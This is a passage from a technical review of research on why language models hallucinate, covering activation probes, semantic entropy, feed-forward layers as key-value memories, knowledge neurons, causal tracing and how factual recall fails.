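|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Activations at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Activations at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
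| Activations at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probes that read the answer itself did best in every column. Their advantage over the output score was smallest on TriviaQA for Llama 3, at 0.04, and was only 0.10 on the same test for Mistral. TriviaQA is the closest of these tests to recalling a stored fact, so for facts much of the information was available without looking inside the model. Probes at the end of the question scored 0.76 and 0.77 on TriviaQA, so some sign of whether the model will answer correctly is present before it writes anything, though this sign may only reflect how obscure the question is.

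Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, which could suggest a general internal signal for truth in models, but they were only slightly higher than the AUCs from output scores alone. A probe could also score well by consistently ranking wrong answers above right ones. The probes transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles. A developer who wants to use a probe on legal questions would probably need labelled errors from legal questions.

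### Right answers that the model rarely gives

A probe that recognises wrong answers may not reveal the right one. Orgad and colleagues therefore had each model answer the same question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. Accuracy changed little when the model was already mostly right, but rose by as much as 30 to 40 points when it was mostly wrong or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often.

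Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this observation into a definition. For each question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate:

K = pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score / all pairs

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. If a probe gives a higher average K than any method that uses only output probabilities, researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

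They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the correct answer from the dataset never came up, the researchers added it to the list. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's candidates received these scores:

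| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

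The probe ordered all eight pairs correctly, although Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. But the probe put even that answer's chance of being right below 50%. A system that abstained below that threshold would have rejected all six candidates, so a perfect K means only that the probe can rank the answers.

For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe had a higher K than the best output method. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once.

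The practical gains were smaller. The models answered 21.2% of questions correctly when they generated the most likely next token at each step. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy with the probe reached 32.0% when the researchers added missing correct answers by hand, which isn't possible in normal use. The samples included at least one correct answer for 44.3% of questions, so for about a fifth of all questions, a correct answer was available but the probe selected a wrong one.

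Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models, because the method requires a lot of computation. They also used one phrasing per question, although their definition covers all paraphrases. The definition also requires the probe to beat every method based on output probabilities, but they tried only three. The strongest was asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct, and the gap in Llama is small because this method did well. A better question might narrow the gap further.

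### What a successful probe proves

*Inside-Out* compares answers to the same question, so its probe can't succeed just by detecting that the question is about an obscure person. If a model errs mostly on obscure people, a probe could otherwise predict its errors that way, without any information about the particular answer. The researchers also trained the probe on only about 2,000 other questions, so it couldn't have learned the answers from its own training.

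The probe could still be using other shortcuts, such as favouring candidates that share words with the question. In the Volvo example, both correct candidates contain the word "Volvo", which also appears in the question, and no wrong candidate does, so this rule would also put all eight pairs in the right order. Poerner and colleagues found this weakness in questions such as who makes the Apple Watch. This shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the probe also did better on authors and record labels, whose names seldom appear in the question.

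Even if the activations contain the right answer, the model may not use it when it writes. Gao and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA to detect hallucinations from individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. Their training method set most of the probe's weights to zero, leaving fewer than one neuron in a thousand. On new TriviaQA questions, the probe was 70–84% accurate across six models, 14 to 20 points better than the same number of random neurons. They write that this accuracy shows correlation, and that establishing a cause requires intervention. Gao's and Ferrando's teams therefore altered activations and observed how the answers changed.

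The neuron probe transferred better than Orgad and colleagues' results might suggest, but not always. Its accuracy on biomedical questions was 66–76%. Gao and colleagues also asked about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". On these questions, the probe was right 96.7% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B but 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe using random neurons did better. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, likewise report that activations separate true from false answers more clearly on short factual questions than on summaries or common misconceptions, where the activations for true and false answers often overlap.

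### Comparing several answers

Anyone who can ask a question repeatedly can learn more than a single answer reveals. Semantic entropy, the method developed by Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much the answers disagree in meaning. Suppose a model answers five times when asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born:

- "Conti was born in Florence."
- "Florence was Conti's birthplace."
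- "Conti's place of birth was Florence."
- "Conti was born in Rome."
- "Conti came into the world in Naples."

A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Florence gets three of the five answers, and Rome and Naples get one each, so:

entropy = −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.2 × log 0.2) ≈ 0.95

If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be log 5, or 1.61, as if the model had no preference among five cities. *HalluScan* (2026) divides semantic entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.59 here.

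The method can group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and so flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from 2023 and five sets of questions, sampling ten answers to each question. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.687 for a probe on its final hidden state. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Orgad and colleagues later found that probes work much better when they read the answer itself, but they didn't compare probes with semantic entropy, so the two studies don't show which approach is better.

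Semantic entropy needs no labelled errors and no access to the weights. Farquhar and colleagues used a version of it on GPT-4, whose hidden states they couldn't see, to check 150 claims in biographies of 21 people. The main drawback is the computation needed for repeated sampling. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this computation by training a probe to predict the entropy from hidden states. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), the trained probe needs only one pass through the model. Here, looking inside the model lets researchers estimate with less computation something they can already measure from outside.

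Errors that a model repeats every time are hard to recognise from inside the model, although probes would seem most useful there because the method can't detect such errors. Orgad and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions by how the model behaved across 30 attempts and trained probes to predict the category. The AUC was 0.84–0.90 for questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

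Long answers create another difficulty, because once a model writes a false claim, that claim becomes part of the text it continues. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims by four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that began a run, and the later claims were almost four times as common. The comparison leaves out true claims, so it doesn't show how many errors a detector would miss. It also doesn't show that a probe would catch them, because Chakrabarti traced the problem by comparing each model's probabilities with those of a stronger model, which a user may not have.

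### What search, scoring and statistics leave open

Developers can also give a model the facts it needs through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends this for medicine because it ties answers to approved sources and makes it safer to refuse when the sources contain no evidence. Because retrieval doesn't alter the model's weights, a hospital can update a treatment guideline by replacing the document instead of finding and editing an old fact inside the model.

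Retrieval therefore removes much of the need to repair stored facts, at least where good documents exist. On Hu and colleagues' scientist questions, most of the models made no mistakes once the full profiles were in the prompt. But a model can still misreport what it has been given, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on HalluHard even with web search, and retrieving the right page doesn't explain why.

Developers can reduce guessing by changing the scoring to reward abstention, and they don't need to know how the model's components work or where it stores facts. But a scoring rule doesn't itself identify which answers are likely to be wrong. Training under such a rule might teach the model to use information already in its activations to identify them, and a probe could help researchers check whether that information exists.

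The statistical account of hallucination poses a deeper problem for the search for a faulty part. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues applies to any system that closely fits the distribution of its training text, whatever its design. A base model can therefore invent a stranger's birthday even when every component works as training shaped it. Gao and colleagues found that the neurons they had identified also predicted errors in base models, which they take as support for the view that hallucination originates in pre-training.

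So explaining why base models hallucinate at all doesn't require finding a broken component. But the theorem only gives a minimum hallucination rate for a whole class of facts and can't identify which birthdays are wrong. It also doesn't cover errors about facts the model has stored, such as the errors Hu and colleagues found. Explaining those requires an account of how a model stores a fact and what happens during retrieval.

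## Where factual knowledge is stored

Research on how models store facts has focused on the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposes reading each of these layers as a set of memories. Each memory has a key, which responds to a pattern in the text, and a value, which makes certain next words more likely.

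### Keys and values

For a vector x that enters the layer, and leaving out constant terms, the layer computes:

FFN(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Training fixes the keys kᵢ and the values vᵢ, which are all lists of weights. The product x · kᵢ is large when x points in roughly the same direction as the key. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the function f turns negative results into zero. Its output is the memory's coefficient, which other researchers call the activation of a neuron. The layer multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. (Attention heads also have "keys" and "values", but those are unrelated.)

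Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model has 4,096 memories per layer, or 65,536 in all. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 passages of training text that gave each key its highest coefficients, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television programmes. Surface patterns were more common in the lower layers and topics in the upper ones. Only one student labelled each key, so the study doesn't show whether a second person would have found the same patterns.

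The researchers read each value by comparing it with every word in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. They then checked whether the value's top word was the one that followed the passage its key responded to most. The words almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from a random word. In one of the clearest cases, the value's top word was "part" and its key responded to phrases such as "owing in large". The word "part" came next in 92% of the 50 passages that key responded to most.

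The study shows that feed-forward layers link patterns in text to likely next words. A memory of this kind can complete a stock phrase, but that falls short of storing a fact, such as where a composer was born. The study left it to later experiments to test whether the layers hold facts in the same way.

### A toy lookup

A layer with two memories is enough to show how such a lookup could produce a hallucination. Suppose the model represents each city by two numbers. The first memory has the key (1, 0), which matches Paris, and a value that adds 1 to the score for "France". The second has the key (0, 1), which matches Rome, and a value that adds 1 to the score for "Italy". The scores are multiplied by 5, and a softmax then turns them into probabilities.

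| City | Vector | Score for France | Score for Italy | Probability of France | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| An invented city | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 82% | 18% |

The model has never seen the invented city, but its name happens to resemble Paris more than Rome, so its vector partly matches both keys. The probability of France is:

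exp(5 × 0.6) / (exp(5 × 0.6) + exp(5 × 0.3)) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 4.5) ≈ 0.82

This layer has no built-in "not found" result, whereas a database would return nothing for a city it didn't contain. The layer returns a blend of its stored values, weighted by how closely the input matches each key, and the softmax turns that blend into an answer with fairly high probability.

Adding the word "unknown" to the vocabulary hardly helps. If no memory promotes the word, its score is 0, and its probability for the invented city is about 4%, compared with 79% for France. To abstain, the model would need another memory whose key responds to unfamiliar names and whose value promotes words like "unknown". A model can learn such a memory only if its training rewards it.

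The toy model's figure of 82% depends on the multiplier, and a multiplier of 1 would give only 57%. The model also leaves out the relation, so it would promote "France" even if the correct completion were the name of the mayor of Paris. In a real transformer, attention can bring in information about the rest of the sentence before the feed-forward layer acts.

Real layers also combine far more memories. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual memory. When it did match one, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of".

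Each layer then adds its output to the result of earlier layers. For roughly a third of the passages, the word the model finally predicted already ranked first after the first few layers. When a feed-forward layer changed the top-ranked word, the new one was rarely the word that layer's own output ranked highest, and was usually a compromise between that output and the earlier result. The sum can therefore produce a false answer even if no single memory promotes it strongly, and one misleading memory may not affect the answer.

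### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons responsible for particular facts in BERT-base, the smaller version of Google's 2018 model. BERT-base has 12 layers and 36,864 feed-forward neurons. The 27,738 facts came from ParaRel, the collection of paraphrased templates that Elazar and colleagues built to test consistency, with an average of between eight and nine phrasings per relation.

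For each neuron, they calculated an attribution score at the position of the blank. If w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is w, the score is:

score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

P′ is the slope of P. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value, w̄. When only that neuron varies, the total is P(w̄) − P(0), so a neuron scores 0.1 if switching it off lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.4 to 0.3. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

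For each phrasing of a fact, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top-scoring one. They then selected those that recurred in most phrasings, hoping to discard neurons that responded only to wording or grammar.

The procedure left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. It also largely fixed that number, so the average doesn't show that a fact occupies about four neurons, as some readers concluded. The researchers first required a neuron to recur in 70% of phrasings, then adjusted this threshold until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The overlap between the sets is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons may therefore belong to a relation, such as "capital of", rather than to one fact.

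Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35% or rise to about 66%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also tested neurons chosen only because they were highly active. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

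The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose neurons by an attribution score that measures how much the probability falls when a neuron is off, which is the same effect they then tested. The doubling test is more independent, and so is a test on new text. For each fact, Dai and colleagues collected web passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and hid the answer. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages collected for the subject alone and about zero on random ones. For Ireland and Dublin, sentences calling Dublin the capital produced the strongest activation, while sentences that only mentioned both places produced much less.

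*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the method to models that process images as well as text. It compares the neurons it identifies with those from an earlier method. Suppressing the earlier method's neurons disturbed other knowledge least, but it also did less to remove the target fact. Checking only whether the model retains other facts can therefore make badly chosen neurons look good.

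### Activation patching and causal tracing

Activation patching can show what happens earlier in the sentence, while the model is processing the subject's name, which attribution at the blank can't do. The researcher runs a model on two different inputs, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the second run's output moves towards that of the first, the copied value carries information that affects the answer.

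Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing. They applied it to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completes correctly. Each trace takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the vector for every token at every layer.
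2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle", so the model loses much of its information about the subject.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one vector, at one token and one layer, with its clean version. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The total effect is the difference between the clean and corrupted probabilities of "Seattle". The indirect effect of a restored vector is the amount that restoring it alone adds to the corrupted probability. Over the 1,000 facts, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, so the average total effect was just under 19 percentage points.

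Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for every token and layer. The table shows where restoration had large effects and, for comparison, the effect of attention at the subject's last token.

| What they restored | Token | Layers | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole running vector | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 points |
| Feed-forward outputs | Last token of the subject | Ten layers around 17 | 6.6 points |
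| Attention outputs | Last token of the subject | Ten layers | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | Ten layers around 32 | About 8 points |

(An appendix to the paper gives a smaller figure for the first row, about 6.5 points.) The importance of late layers at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model makes its prediction there. The peak in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, was a new finding.

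A restored vector may carry information from an earlier layer, so the first row doesn't show which component produced that information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding the later feed-forward layers at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring them in higher layers worked about as well as before. This pattern did not appear when they held the attention outputs in their corrupted state instead. This is good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers do something essential with the subject's name.

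Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers take in a representation of the subject and add properties associated with it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They found a similar pattern in GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. In both models, attention in the first layers mattered more at the subject's last token than in GPT-2 XL, and the researchers thought it might have a larger role in storing facts.

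Their hypothesis also changes what counts as a memory. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as a memory with its own value. Meng and colleagues treat the whole pattern of activations as the key, and the layer's second weight matrix, W, as what turns it into a value:

W × (pattern for the subject) ≈ vector for its properties

One matrix can hold many such pairs, and they can share neurons. Suppose Paris gives two neurons activations of 1 and 1, while Rome gives them 1 and −1. For each unit of activation, the first neuron adds half a point to both France and Italy, while the second adds half a point to France and subtracts half a point from Italy. Paris then scores 1 for France and 0 for Italy, and Rome scores the reverse. Switching off the second neuron leaves the two countries tied for both cities. Both facts depend on both neurons, so damage to either neuron affects both facts.

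### How local are the results?

Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in the top layers of BERT, whereas Meng and colleagues' tracing results point to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. Part of this difference probably comes from their methods. Dai and colleagues examined only the position of the blank, where the model assembles its answer. Meng and colleagues compared positions and found the middle-layer peak at the subject. They also tried integrated gradients, the technique behind Dai's attribution scores, and reported that it picked up local features but missed the larger pattern.

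Causal tracing doesn't pick out a single layer, either. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of only one feed-forward layer, the effect was generally negligible. They had to restore ten layers at once, about a fifth of the layers in GPT-2 XL, to get the 6.6-point gain. They inferred that the decisive information builds up across layers.

The averages also hide exceptions. When the model was asked who made Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the end of the name. When it was asked where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was mainly the title "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of her biography. Saynova and colleagues found many such shortcuts among facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, so an average over correct completions probably mixes recall with guessing.

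Results also depend on the strength of the noise. The researchers set its standard deviation at three times that of the model's token vectors. With much weaker noise, the corrupted run stayed so close to the clean one that they could hardly measure the effect of restoring anything. The main pattern held under several other changes, including adding noise to the token after the subject.

Restoration and suppression also show different things. If restoring a vector brings back the answer, that vector carries enough information to help, but the model may be able to produce the same answer without it. If switching off a neuron removes the answer, the model was relying on that neuron, though perhaps for grammar or the type of answer rather than the fact itself.

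### Room for rare facts

If facts are stored in the weights, a model of a given size can hold only a limited number of them. Researchers can measure the information in stored facts in bits and divide by the number of parameters to get a capacity in bits per parameter. A birthday contains about 8.5 bits, and a birthplace picked from 1,024 equally likely cities contains 10. At an illustrative rate of one bit per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store the birthdays and birthplaces of about 54 million people, with no room left for their names, grammar, or anything else the model needs.

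In the 2024 study that Gan and colleagues describe, capacity rose in proportion to model size and had a negative exponential relationship with the number of passes through the training data. This presumably means that each extra pass adds less than the one before. A model with free capacity can therefore still fail to store a fact that appeared only once or twice during training.

Gottesman and colleagues trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia. Increasing model size helped mainly with facts whose subject and answer appeared together more often in the training text. This suggests that exposure during training limits a model's knowledge of rare facts at least as much as model size does.

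OLMo-2-1B, which is similar in size and design to the study's models but was trained on far more text, answered 13.9% of the PopQA questions correctly, against 7.4% for the study's best result. Most of the gap came from rare facts, and the extra training text presumably mentioned many of them more often. Limited capacity alone can't explain the lower score, since both models have about a billion parameters.

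The models also learned facts better when the training text named the people and things involved than when it used phrases such as "the team". Counting the documents that mention an obscure person can therefore overstate how much a model could have learned about them. A model with more parameters can store more rare facts, but a developer may also have to repeat those facts in clearly worded training text or let the model look them up.

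### Facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, called the idea that feed-forward weights store knowledge "at best, an oversimplification". They applied Dai's method to English grammar, where "those horses" is correct but "that horses" is not. A model that writes correct English must link the two words somehow. They argued that if the method finds neurons for this link as easily as for capital cities, it isn't specifically detecting factual knowledge.

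Researchers applied a method for locating facts in BERT to 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the word before the noun, such as "those" or "that" before "horses". The method identified one neuron, in a layer near the top, for 93% of the pairings of "this" with a noun and 75% of those with "that". It identified another neuron for every pairing with "these" or "those". These grammar neurons were in the same top layers as neurons for facts, and by several measures the method localised grammar about as sharply as facts.

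Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several", and raised that of most singular ones. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which appears more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues therefore concluded that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

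The intervention had little effect on which word BERT favoured. BERT favoured the correct word in all the test sentences of one type before the intervention and in 94.8% afterwards. In three other sets, the drop was between 2.0 and 2.7 points. A neuron can measurably change a probability without determining the answer, which Niu and colleagues suggest depends on the rest of the model. Dai's 29% average fall in probability also doesn't show how often the correct answer stopped being the most probable.

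Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing. When they tested grammar, they found no separate peaks, early in the feed-forward layers and late in attention. Many individual facts didn't show them either. This is consistent with the exceptions Meng and colleagues had reported, but it suggests that the roles of the feed-forward layers and attention are less regularly separated than the average over 1,000 facts implies.

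Their last objection is that a real change in the model's knowledge should also appear when the fact is reversed or reworded with a synonym, and their edits did not carry over in this way. They used the editing method from Meng's paper to make GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with Rome, but the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain.

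Meng and colleagues had already conceded in 2022 that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated with Seattle first, so changing both requires two edits. The Ottawa result is consistent with the model storing one association for each direction and the edit changing only one of them. This counts against the idea that the model works like a database with one record per fact, but it doesn't show that the feed-forward layers store nothing about Canada.

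The grammar experiment doesn't rule out stored facts either, because one set of weights can hold both grammatical and factual links. Niu and colleagues accept that these weights store complex patterns that people can interpret. They disagree with the other teams partly over what counts as "knowledge". Under the stricter definitions that Fierro and colleagues discuss, a model that says Rome is Canada's capital but can't draw the simplest conclusion from it doesn't know it. The fill-in-the-blank test that Dai and colleagues used requires only one correct completion.

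If the layers hold many overlapping associations between names, phrases and likely next words, a model can produce a false answer using the same weights that produce a true one. In the toy lookup, for example, the invented city gets "France" from a memory that works correctly for Paris. If the layers instead held separate records, a missing record would be the natural place to look for the cause of a false answer.

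### Evidence from newer models

The founding experiments used models from 2018 to 2022, and recent models differ from them in design. Geva's formula pairs each value with one key, but in models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, two sets of weights, one called a gate, together determine each neuron's activation. The layer's output is still a sum of value vectors weighted by activations, so researchers can interpret it in much the same way. Recent models can also be much larger. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, more than twelve times as many as BERT-base.

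*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the key-value memories of the 2020 account with a more recent tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, many of which have a readable meaning. Researchers adopted it partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. As the title indicates, the model's own key-value memories come close to the autoencoder in interpretability. This makes the 2020 account more useful than many researchers had assumed, but some readable neurons, such as the one that completes "in large part", don't hold facts.

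Fine-tuning experiments by Zucchet and colleagues in 2025 more directly support the view that facts are stored in the feed-forward layers. The models lost old facts while their attention patterns barely changed. This evidence doesn't depend on attribution scores or noise, but the models were very small.

Identifying individual neurons remains unreliable in larger models. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) searched five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for neurons that predict hallucinations, rather than neurons that store facts. When they repeated the search with different random seeds, two lists shared, on average, only 47% of the neurons that appeared in either. Several sets of neurons can evidently predict hallucinations almost equally well, so a list from a single search is weak evidence that the model itself relies on those neurons.

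## How a stored fact is recalled, and how recall fails

A fact stored in a model's weights affects its answer only if the words of the question lead the model to retrieve it. For example, to complete "Beats Music is owned by" correctly, the model has to combine what it has stored about Beats Music with the relation "owned by" and make the result, "Apple", available at the word "by", where it predicts the next word.

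Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how this happens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They describe three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add information about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. Later attention heads at that token extract "Apple" from the subject's vector.

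### Blocking attention

Only attention moves information between tokens, so researchers can block it at chosen layers to find out where the information moves. An attention head turns its scores into weights with a softmax, and Geva and colleagues set the score for a blocked token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. For example, if a head at "by" gives a weight of 0.6 to "Music", 0.3 to "owned" and 0.1 to "by", blocking "Music" raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the head receives nothing directly from the subject.

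The researchers blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject does. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

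### Reading a vector with the logit lens

To see what the subject's vector contains when attention reads it, the researchers used the logit lens. A model normally compares only its final vector with the vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison with a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

p(z) = softmax(E × LayerNorm(z))

Here z is the vector, LayerNorm rescales it, and E is a table with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. Suppose we leave out the rescaling, z is (2, 1), and the rows for "football", "the" and "piano" are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The scores are then 3, 1 and −1, so "football" gets a probability of about 87%.

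Geva and colleagues listed the 50 tokens that ranked highest for the vector at the last token of each subject's name. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". If the sentence begins with his name, this vector can't depend on the words after the name, because a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The model collects many attributes in advance, and a later step has to select the relevant one.

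The researchers then checked what share of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far higher than at other positions in the prompt. The lists also included tokens that were not useful. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2 XL's list contained "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

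Few of these attributes come from the vectors the model starts with. Even the starting token with the highest share for each subject averaged only 19% in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J. The researchers switched off either the attention or the feed-forward outputs in ten consecutive layers and found that the early feed-forward layers contributed most of the attributes.

Attention carries the answer to the end of the prompt, and it appears to store some factual knowledge too. The weights of the extracting heads often contain links between subjects and attributes. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, so the rest work in some other way.

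They studied only correct answers, some of which may not have involved recall. Saynova and colleagues later examined what is apparently the same set of 1,209 GPT-2 XL prompts and found that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts. The steps also vary with the model's design. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-style models, but finds that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

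### Enrichment failures and extraction failures

Yu and colleagues (2024) investigated which of these steps fails when a model gives a false answer. The models they used are now outdated, but their study is still the most direct attempt to sort errors by internal cause.

They tested three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on about 80,000 prompts made from ParaRel, using only relations with a single right answer. They allowed only capitalised words as answers and dropped prompts for which the model's 50 most likely tokens included no capitalised word.

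The researchers then applied the logit lens to the output of every feed-forward layer at the last token of the subject. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved enough information but failed to select the answer, which they call an extraction failure. If the right answer never ranked that high, they call the error an enrichment failure. For example, suppose a model says the composer Conti was born in Rome, when the right answer is Florence. The error is an extraction failure if "Florence" reached the top 1% in any of these layers, and an enrichment failure otherwise.

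| | Llama 2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept | 50,682 | 41,387 | 32,477 |
| Right answers | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment failures, share of errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction failures, share of errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |
| Enrichment failures, share of all prompts | 11.1% | 22.7% | 49.4% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J had more enrichment failures because it lacked general knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia was slightly less accurate than GPT-J but had less than half its share of enrichment failures.

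The 1% rule is also easy to pass. In Llama 2 it covers 320 tokens, enough for every large Italian city, so "Florence" could qualify just because Conti's name sounds Italian. If a word's rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, the word would reach the top 1% at least once about 28% of the time. The rule does separate right answers from wrong ones, because nearly all correctly answered prompts passed it. But some of the errors classified as extraction failures under the rule probably involve facts the model never stored.

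To test whether these components cause the errors, the researchers used a form of activation patching. They measured how strongly a model favoured the wrong answer over the right one:

y = log(p(wrong answer) / p(right answer))

Here, y is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's. If these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, y is about 1.1. The researchers added random noise to the subject's starting vectors and selected noise that was meant to make the model favour the right answer. (The paper gives the selection rule as y below 1, but the model favours the right answer only when y is below 0.) They then exchanged single outputs between the noisy and ordinary runs. In enrichment failures, the outputs that changed y most came from lower feed-forward layers at the subject, while in extraction failures they came from upper attention layers at the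 end of the prompt.

This supports the claim that the two groups of errors arise in different places. It is weaker evidence that the model had stored the right answer. Noise removes information about the subject, so it may have led to the right answer only by weakening a misleading association.

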